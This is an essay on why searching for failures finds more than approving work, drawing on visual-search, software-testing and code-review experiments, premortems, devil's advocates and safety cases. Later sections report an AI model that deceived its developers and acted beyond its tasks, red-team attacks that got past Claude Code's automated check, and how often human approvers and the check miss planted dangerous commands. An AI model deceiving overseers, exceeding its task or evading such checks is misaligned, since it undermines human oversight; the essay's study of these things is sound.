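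Airports have used planted targets for years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and screeners who spot it are immediately told that it was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Becker and colleagues say it has mainly been used so far to train screeners and monitor their performance, but suggest it may also directly help them find real threats. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over a second reader.

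The evidence for second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it didn't, and they warn that adding one may cost too much. Several cheaper ideas have failed. Showing people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at made no difference, and neither did showing each display one half at a time.

Incentives work somewhat better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. People can also overcorrect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which researchers exaggerated how many cancers people had missed, and people responded by reporting too many.

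### Do counterexample hunts escape the effect?

A person asked to find a failure may at first expect one to be there, which should help. *Great expectations* reports that minor differences in the initial instructions had a major effect on search when people received no feedback. But people who expected more targets didn't search more completely. When a display held two targets, people with high expectations found both 53% of the time, compared with 56% for people with low expectations.

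If real failures are rare, calling the task a hunt is unlikely to keep people searching carefully for long. The expectation of finding a failure is then also wrong, and someone who finds nothing a hundred times in a row has good reason to drop it. She is then in the same position as the airport screener, and she can give up early as long as she is allowed to answer "I found none".

In the three experiments in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item in each display that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was present, so people couldn't answer that it was absent. The same displays produced a strong prevalence effect under normal instructions but no detectable one under this instruction. Becker and colleagues note the drawback that people also pick an item from every display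 without a target. Other researchers therefore asked people to decide whether the item they had picked really was a target, and the prevalence effect came back in that decision.

For a shell command, the equivalent question would be "In what situation is this line most likely to do harm?" Every line has an answer, so the reviewer can't finish without naming a situation. If she then has to judge for herself whether the harm is real, the prevalence effect will probably return, as it did in the laboratory. But she can often test the situation instead. For example, she can empty the variable and print the command to see what it would delete. The output will be the same however many harmless commands she has already reviewed.

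This only works for failures that an easy test can expose. She can't run a test to find out whether a user wanted the branches on a shared server deleted. Testing also takes a lot of work, because if one command in a thousand is harmful, she has to name and try a bad case for each of the other 999 as well. The people in Taylor's experiments had every item in front of them, but a reviewer has to think of the harmful situation first, and it may be missing from the possibilities she considers.

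Someone who must always report a failure may also start to count trivial problems as failures. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they would earlier have left out. A concrete example shows that the reported behaviour happens, but somebody still has to decide whether it is bad enough to matter.

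## Do programmers find more faults when they set out to find them?

Programmers have an advantage over airport screeners and radiologists because they can often check a suspected failure by running the program. Software testing adopted both halves of the popular view long ago. Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), Glenford Myers defined testing as running a program with the intent of finding errors. He thought the intent mattered because people who want to show that a program works tend to choose inputs that are unlikely to break it. Experiments can test Myers's claim because it is about how people behave, whereas Dijkstra's remark is a matter of logic.

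### What testers try

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software against a written specification. They tended to test only whether the software did what it was specified to do. If a form is specified to accept phone numbers, for example, a tester with this habit enters a phone number but doesn't try letters, a blank or a plus sign. More expert testers did this somewhat less.

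Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found this bias in every condition they tried. It was weaker when testers had more expertise or a more complete specification. In some cases it was stronger when the program contained errors, which is when it does the most harm.

A more complete specification may help without changing anyone's habits. If it describes what should happen when someone types letters into the phone field, that becomes one more case to check. Leventhal and colleagues had testers think aloud and concluded that the specification drove the testers' hypotheses, which fits this explanation. If so, the testers were much like the readers of the incomplete fault trees, who gave too little weight to whatever the diagram left out.

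Gül Çalikli and Ayşe Bener later measured the bias with adapted versions of Wason's puzzles. People with stronger logical reasoning did better, but those with more experience in development or testing did not. Solving a puzzle and testing a program are different tasks, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the 1994 results on expertise. According to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a literature survey, confirmation bias in testing increases the number of defects in released software.

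Salman, Turhan and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, compare how many of a tester's cases follow the specification with how many go beyond it. They set out to repeat an experiment in which 43 master's students designed tests for a music application. The researchers had listed 18 possible tests that followed the specification and 50 that went beyond it, yet the students wrote considerably more of the first kind. Students with half as much time did not favor that kind more strongly.

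The students' lecturers had encouraged them in every class to think of cases outside the specification, yet much of the habit evidently remained. The encouragement may still have helped, but there was no group without it to compare them with. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* says that the field lacks remedies for the habit, and reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT has it too.

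A test that follows the specification can expose a fault, as any positive test can. But in a 2013 experiment at a company, Adnan Čaušević and colleagues found that tests of behaviour the requirements did not mention were more likely to detect defects than tests that followed the specification.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

Code reviewers can overlook a class of problems if nobody mentions it. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners which issues they focus on in a review, and only nine mentioned security. When the researchers then brought it up, 111 said they always consider it.

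In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of such a reminder. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users of a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit, in the code. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever a certain database error occurred, and it used MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords that attackers can break quickly.

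The researchers asked everyone to take the review seriously and to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. They gave one randomly chosen group no further instruction. They told the other three groups that they were interested in security issues, and gave them a definition of a vulnerability. Two of those groups also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some irrelevant to the code, and the other had seven, all relevant.

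| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The share of reviewers who found at least one vulnerability tripled, from 24% (8 of 33) without the instruction to 72% (84 of 117) with it. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

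A threefold rise is still large, but the instruction both gave reviewers something to search for and told them what kind of fault it was. Several reviewers without the instruction said they had been concentrating on other things, and one had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture", so this group was not approving the code as secure either. No group was asked to find a way for the code to fail without a hint about where to look, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the search and how much from the hint.

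Braz and colleagues also didn't count false alarms. They recorded only whether each reviewer pointed out each of the two flaws, so the instructed reviewers may have reported many security problems that weren't there. The whole gain probably didn't come from reviewers being readier to complain, because a vague complaint would not have counted as a find. But a team that adopted the instruction would have to deal with every false alarm.

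The experiment also doesn't show what reviewers might miss when they concentrate on security, because the researchers had removed every other problem they knew of from the code. Like the radiologist looking for pneumonia, a reviewer looking for leaked passwords might miss something else, such as a wrong calculation.

### What checklists add

Both checklists contained questions that pointed to the two vulnerabilities, yet neither made a significant difference compared with the instruction alone. The groups were small, though, so a useful benefit is still possible. For the MD5 flaw, the gap between the short checklist and the instruction alone was 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +28.

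Reviewers' explanations suggest why the benefit might be small. Many of those who missed the MD5 flaw despite having a checklist said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it. A reviewer who believes that MD5 is strong will answer yes to a checklist question about whether the code uses a strong method. A few reviewers read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

Braz and colleagues summarise earlier studies of review checklists, which had mixed results. In one, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms as students without one. Three others found no significant differences between reviewers with and without a checklist.

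Similar instructions have helped people who write code. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to write code for storing passwords, and explicitly asked half of them to make the storage secure. Twelve of those 20 students achieved some degree of security, and none of the other 20 stored the passwords securely. But telling developers that security counts may not be enough. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 44 professional developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security. Only a few explicitly considered it while working with an AI assistant, and nobody produced a fully secure program, with or without the assistant.

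### Telling reviewers that a flaw exists

A reviewer who knows there is something to find has a stronger reason to keep looking. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, without mentioning security, to review code for managing employees' vacations. The code failed to check something users typed, and this flaw had two versions.

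One version inserted the employee's ID directly into a database query, so an attacker could change what the database did by typing query language instead of an ID. This attack, SQL injection, appears in textbooks and a well-known web comic. The other version accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unintended advantage by entering a negative number.

After the review, participants answered questions about their security knowledge. The researchers then told them the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who hadn't found it to look again.

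| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 of the other 28 (46%) | 7 of the other 52 (13%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Altogether 66 people found the flaw at first, 20 of the other 80 found it after the warning, and 60 never did.

No comparison group looked again without a warning, so a second look alone might have been enough for some of the 20. A little evidence against that comes from an ordinary bug in the same code, which 76 people found in the first review and nobody found in the second. If a second look were enough, some of the people who had missed the bug should have caught it then. But they were now looking for a security flaw, and may have ignored the bug or not bothered to report it.

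For some reviewers, the warning only changed how much evidence they needed before reporting. In three of the explanations for finding the SQL injection late, the reviewer had noticed it the first time but wasn't sure it was a problem. Other reviewers looked for a vulnerability but mistook the ordinary bug for it. Eight explanations for missing the unchecked number were of this kind.

The warning gave people an assurance that reviewers rarely have in practice. Even so, 45 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number missed it again. This flaw is simple to understand and fix, but no famous attack brings it to mind. Looking for a fault seems to help most when people already have some idea of what to look for.

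### Leaving the odd cases to a machine

A single input such as −1 could have exposed the unchecked number. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) advises testers to fight their confirmation bias by trying negative values, text and other nonsense that may break the code. Programmers also have tools that try such inputs by the thousand, whatever the tester's habits. A small Python function shows how they work:

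```
def common(a, b):
    shared = set()
    for x in a:
        for y in b:
            if x == y:
                shared.add(x)
    return sorted(shared)
```

The function returns the values that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it returns [1].

In *property-based testing*, a programmer writes down a property that should hold for every input, and the computer searches for a counterexample. Suppose she writes that the result should equal a sorted list of all the elements of `a` that also occur in `b`. The search then goes like this:

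1. The tool generates random lists, such as [7, 3] and [3, 9]. The function returns [3], which is what the property predicts, so the tool tries more lists.
2. It reaches [4, 0, 4, 9] and [2, 4]. The function returns [4], but the property predicts [4, 4].
3. The tool simplifies the example by deleting elements and lowering numbers for as long as the mismatch remains. It ends with [0, 0] and [0].

The short example makes it easy to see that the property fails when `a` contains a repeated value. The tool can't show whether the mistake is in the function or the property, so the programmer has to decide. Since the function is supposed to leave out repeats, she should correct the property.

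People often miss this mistake when they read it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed programmers a version of this function with an assertion, a check that a program runs on its own results. A language model had written the assertion, and it failed for the same lists as the property above. It mentioned repeats, but counted them in the result instead of in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who judged the assertion recognised that it was wrong.

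With random lists of five numbers from 0 to 9, about one pair in three would expose the mistake. With numbers up to a million, the lists would rarely contain a repeat, and only about one pair in 20 billion would expose it. The tool generates each case, so the tester doesn't have to, but someone still has to choose a range of inputs likely to reveal failures.

*Fuzzing* also runs a program on generated inputs, but it doesn't need a property because a fuzzer only checks for crashes or similar problems. Many fuzzers also record which lines of the program each input reaches, and build on inputs that reach new lines. A fuzzer that starts with [3] and [5] would not reach the line that adds a value to `shared`. If it changes the 5 to a 3, it reaches that line and keeps the new pair. If it then adds the letter "a" to both lists, Python stops with an error because it can't order a number and a letter.

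That input shows that the function can crash, but the crash is a fault only if the function was meant to accept letters. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would also miss a function that returned the wrong list without crashing.

*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. Kaufman and Murali also showed people an assertion for this function that requires every returned value to occur in both lists and the result to be in order without repeats. The assertion is correct in that it never rejects a right answer, and 92% of those who judged it said it was correct. But it would also pass a broken function that always returned an empty list.

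A mutation tool reveals such gaps by making small changes to the program, one at a time, and running the tests after each. If it replaces `==` with `!=`, the function returns [1] for the lists [1] and [2], and the assertion fails because 1 isn't in the second list. If it changes the last line to return an empty list, the assertion passes for every input. The programmer can close the gap by requiring that every shared value appear in the result.

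The altered programs are a kind of seeded failure, and as usual, real faults may not resemble them. Some alterations also don't change what the program does. If the tool changes the code to add `y` to `shared` instead of `x`, the function still works, because `x` and `y` are equal at that point. No test could catch that change, and a person may have to work out why.

All three tools help with thinking of unexpected cases, which people in the experiments did poorly. People still have to say what the program should do and judge whether a strange result matters. The tools also don't remove Dijkstra's limit, and the rule of three doesn't apply when a program handles inputs designed to make it fail without failing.

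### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Reviewers say they have become stricter now that AI agents write many of the changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about changes written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 61% said they required more evidence. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human one. For an AI-written change, 55% said reasoning through critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve it, compared with 29% for a human one. Reviewers who actually do this are partly replacing approval with a search for failing cases.

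The evidence on code reviewers is less clear. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as generated by a language model. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that they were no more thorough. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score who found them, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped reviewers find more.

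Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects, and its data suggest that human review has not kept up with the volume of code. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. These figures suggest that reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, but on nearly three times as much code.

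*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares changes by agents and by people in the same projects. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were commands that steered the agent. Among changes that received a review, people were the only reviewers for 8% of the agents' changes and 25% of the human ones. AI reviews may not make up for this difference, since *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study in which they helped experts find a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

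AI-written code does seem to need the scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of accepted agent-written changes had a verified follow-up fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human changes. The 4.5% includes only faults that someone noticed and fixed, so the share of accepted changes with a fault may be higher.

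The experiment by Kaufman and Murali gives the most direct measure of how well people judge AI-written material. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, had written for 26 short functions. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Kaufman and Murali designed the experiment to study explanatory comments and found this difference in accuracy incidentally.

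The programmers did better than chance. They rejected 49% of the wrong assertions but only 26% of the correct ones, whereas tossing a coin would have rejected about half of each. Their approval was still weak evidence that an assertion was correct. If half of all assertions are wrong, about 41% of those that such reviewers accept are wrong.

Experience with programming, Python or assertions didn't predict who did better. Comments that explained the assertion didn't help overall, and comments that left something out made people more confident than no comment did. This fits Spinellis's warning that a reviewer can accept an AI-written change while mistakenly believing she understands it.

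People took 123 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Kaufman and Murali also had ten programmers think aloud to see how they judged the assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example that made it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. They only occasionally tried to break an assertion that seemed right. Kaufman and Murali asked people only to judge the assertions, so their experiment can't show whether asking for a failing example would have raised the 49%.

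## Do premortems, devil's advocates and red teams find what reviewers miss?

A programmer who suspects a fault can often check by running the program, but a manager who suspects that a project will fail usually has no such test, and her colleagues may not want to hear about it. Organisations have therefore made looking for failures part of somebody's job. They may ask a team to imagine that its plan has failed, appoint someone to argue against the plan, require a written argument that a system is safe, or pay people to attack the system.

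### Imagining that the plan has failed

The best-known exercise of this kind is the *premortem*, which the psychologist Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described for managers:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. She tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
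4. People take turns to read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have shared them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In *The Pre-Mortem*, a National Weather Service handout that follows an earlier book by Klein, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows a total and embarrassing disaster but not its cause.

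In an ordinary review, people are asked what might go wrong, and they can answer "nothing much." A premortem rules that answer out, much as Taylor's instruction to pick the most target-like item did in the visual search experiments. For the command that empties a build folder, the question would be, "It is tomorrow morning, and this command has deleted a colleague's documents. What happened?"

Klein gives two examples of premortems that worked. In the first, a team was preparing software for military planners. Someone who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting pointed out during the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. In the second, an executive realised that a research team would have no time to prepare its business case before a corporate review, though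 nobody had mentioned time constraints during the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

In both examples, somebody in the room apparently already had the crucial information. The premortem may have helped people say what they knew more than it helped them notice anything new. That is valuable in a company where people keep quiet out of politeness, but it wouldn't help a reviewer working alone much.

### What went up by 30%?

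Klein's article cites one research paper, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an outcome has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

Mitchell and colleagues' paper doesn't support Klein's word "correctly", because they didn't assess how good the reasons were. In *The premortem*, Collins compares Klein's sentence with the original finding that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a later health-services paper, exaggerates the finding further by describing the 30% as a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

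A team that would have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen. If the extra three are as good as the rest, the team is more likely to have named what will actually go wrong, but counting the reasons doesn't show whether they are that good or just padding that gives the project manager more to read.

Several later experiments measured confidence instead. Collins describes one from 2010 by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins. In it, 178 students used one of five procedures to assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons did, or listing only its cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students, compared with students who imagined that the plan had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing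 the premortem in a group rather than alone made no reliable difference.

Losing confidence in a plan is an improvement only if that confidence was too high, and these experiments couldn't show whether it was, because nobody carried the plans out. In Veinott's experiment, confidence also rose most in the premortem group after the students wrote down solutions, although nobody had tried them.

The plan in Keysor's experiment was an email, supposedly from the university's IT department, telling students to change their passwords within five days or lose network access. That looks a lot like phishing, so it would be useful to know how many students raised the possibility. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the premortem led to better ideas, but the results they report are ratings of confidence and understanding.

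A premortem can also turn up reasons for failure that nobody can act on. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies, with 2,345 people in total, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they did no more than the others to improve their results. Some of this blame was probably fair, since bad luck can make a basketball prediction wrong, but luck is a less convincing reason for missing a health goal.

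The best evidence that premortems find real failures comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins describes in detail. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to identify the risks of a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that would set it off near its target. The torpedo had previously used only a contact fuse.

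A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams identified significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. The plan was based on a real project whose planners had missed some rare and potentially catastrophic risks, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying those. These results come much closer to measuring whether teams find real problems than a longer list of risks or a drop in confidence does.

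There were only about 20 teams, though, and they all worked on the same plan. The brainstorming teams were also looking for risks, so the experiment shows that one way of searching for failures beat another, but not how either compares with asking people to approve the plan.

### Objecting because someone has to

A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever their own view of it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official's job was to argue against making a person a saint.

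In a 1986 experiment on business decisions, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to accept them.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups where one member sincerely disagreed and groups where one member had been told to disagree. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. In related work from the same year, Nemeth found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. People in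 the group may feel that they have heard the other side and dealt with it.

Given these results, an organisation can't assume its decisions have been tested just because it told a reviewer to object. If everyone knows the reviewer has to say something, they learn little about the proposal from her objection. A reviewer who really has doubts would be better, and the experiments on whose claim people test suggest it also helps if she didn't write the proposal.

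However, Nemeth studied how objections affect the people who hear them, not whether objectors find real faults. Sincerity matters when listeners have to decide how seriously to take an argument, but it matters much less when the objector can show them a counterexample. If he empties the variable and prints a command that would delete the whole file system, the developer has no reason to care whether he was worried about the line or had been told to object. The case against assigned dissent is therefore strongest for questions of judgement, such as whether an agent should have understood "clean up old branches" to include the ones on the shared server.

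### Arguing that a system is safe

In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, companies often have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The author starts with a broad claim, such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe to fly", and divides it into narrower ones until each can be supported directly by evidence such as a test or a calculation. A safety case is much more informative than a bare approval because other people can inspect the reasoning, but its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe.

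In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the accident, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced a safety case for these aircraft a couple of years earlier, but it left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have caught the danger.

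Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork. A good record can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, but the people preparing the case treated it as settling that the aircraft was safe. He suggested calling such documents "risk cases" to remind authors to look for risks.

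Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the criticism more general in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She proposed that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The Nimrod safety case is weak evidence about safety cases in general, because it was bad by any standard. A defender of safety cases could add that a written argument gives critics something definite to attack. But that helps only if somebody attacks it, and Leveson argues that this isn't part of the author's task.

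John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed a way to include it, which they call *eliminative argumentation*. The author lists reasons to doubt the claim, known as *defeaters*, and becomes more confident only by removing them. Take the claim that the corrected build line, which stops if the variable is empty, deletes nothing but build files. There are three places to look for doubts:

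- **The claim itself:** somebody may have set the variable to his home directory.
- **The evidence:** the test runs may have used an older version of the script.
- **The step from one to the other:** the line may have passed every test on the developer's machine and still fail on one with a different setup.

Each defeater gives a reviewer a specific failure to look for, which seemed to help the code reviewers who were told that security mattered. The developer could remove the first of the three defeaters by making the script refuse any folder outside the project, which would leave two.

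Such a score isn't a probability, because the one doubt left out of 20 may concern a failure that will kill somebody. The author may also have left such a failure off the list, like the people who didn't notice that whole branches were missing from the diagram of why a car won't start. Eliminative argumentation makes authors search for failures, but it doesn't show whether their list is complete.

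AI researchers have adopted safety cases, and some of their 2025 proposals include a search for failures. *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, concerns an AI agent that might leak data from the company using it. The evidence comes from a red team that builds models to leak data in a copy of the agent's working environment. The argument depends on whether the red team brought out those models' full ability to leak data, and on whether the company's protections work as well in real use as in the test.

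*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, comes closer to eliminative argumentation. It applies a defeater-based method to the claim that a model can't give criminals meaningful help with cyberattacks, and proposes a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify how much confidence such an argument deserves, but they thought that trying improved the argument.

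Both papers are worked examples, and the documents that companies publish about real models apply the idea more loosely. In a pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic listed ways one of its models could contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes, and argued that each was unlikely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. Anthropic has published more reports of this kind in 2026. They resemble a list of defeaters with an answer to each. Having an outside critic is an improvement on what happened with the Nimrod, although the company that developed the model still writes the first list.

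### A model that OpenAI didn't release

A red team for an AI model tries to produce failures instead of arguing about whether they could happen. A recorded failure shows that the model can fail in that way. Because a model may respond differently each time, the red team has to repeat the test to find out how often the model fails that way. When a red team finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the team searched, as it does for any approval.

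Almost every AI model fails in some way that testers can demonstrate, so a developer who refused to release any model with a known failure would release almost nothing. The developer has to decide which failures matter and how many to accept.

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026, confirming that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the limits of its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters,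 September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Here a search for failures led OpenAI to give up GPT-6.1 Astra, a product it had reason to want. People expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. That ability also made the failures more serious, because fewer people are watching when a model that works alone goes beyond its task.

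The failures could stop the release only because OpenAI had a standard to compare them with. A single deceptive answer would have disproved the claim that the model never deceives anyone, but people could already doubt that claim without a new test. If a company has no such standard, the failures its testers find may just be added to a list of known issues.

The decision was also the easier kind to justify, because testers who have found serious failures can show them to whoever wants to go ahead. But when a company releases a model, it has to rely on what its testers didn't find. OpenAI faced that problem with a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. If a developer uses failed tests to guide its changes, passing them later is weaker evidence than passing them the first time would have been, because the changes may have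 fixed little else.

### Testing the repair

Apollo Research and Anthropic dealt with this problem when they worked on the automated check in Claude Code. Apollo first gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the check and advice on strengthening it. Anthropic repaired the check, mostly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the repaired check on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

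On this held-out set, the repaired check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed. Since Anthropic couldn't have tuned the check to those attacks, the repair must have done more than block the examples Apollo had shared. But the repaired check also missed about 2% of the attacks the original had caught.

A small loss of this kind can matter more than it seems to. Across the two sets together, the check had missed 12% of attacks before the repair. Suppose that it had missed the same share of 1,000 held-out attacks:

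| | Caught after the repair | Missed after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught before (880)** | 862 | 18 |
| **Missed before (120)** | 60 | 60 |

The check would now miss 78 attacks, or 7.8%, including 18 that it used to catch. A developer who retested only the 120 known failures would see that 60 were fixed but would not find the 18 new failures. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, she would need to retest about 150 attacks that the check had caught before.

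Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and held-out sets. This figure combines attacks Anthropic had studied with attacks it hadn't, so it doesn't cleanly measure how the check handles new ones. Anthropic also points out that the figure isn't an estimate of how much harm gets through in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the check's weaknesses.

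A held-out set of attacks is a valid test of a repair only if the developer has learned nothing from it. If Apollo now showed Anthropic which of those attacks still worked, and Anthropic repaired the check again, Apollo would have to write a third set to test the new repair. Even then, attacks written by the same people are likely to resemble each other. The attack that Johann Rehberger reported later in August came from outside this programme, so developers have reason to change who searches for attacks as well as which attacks they try.

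Fresh attacks take a lot of resources, but a team that has held a premortem could search again with almost no extra effort. Klein's procedure ends with the project manager looking for ways to strengthen the plan. The leader could then read out the revised plan, announce that it has failed too, and ask everyone to explain why.

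## How well do people catch dangerous actions when they approve the work of AI agents?

A team might hold one premortem for a whole project, but a developer who works with a coding agent may have to approve dozens or even hundreds of actions a day. Before each action, the agent shows the command in a *permission prompt* and waits for a yes or no. In 2026, several research groups measured how well people make these decisions or asked developers how they make them.

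### One dangerous prompt per session

In the largest experiment, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command while working with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of its automated check on the same commands.

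The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two caught, and the rest of the table follows:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

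The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Having a tester review what the check let through would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to catch, just as some inputs were harder for all the separately written programs.

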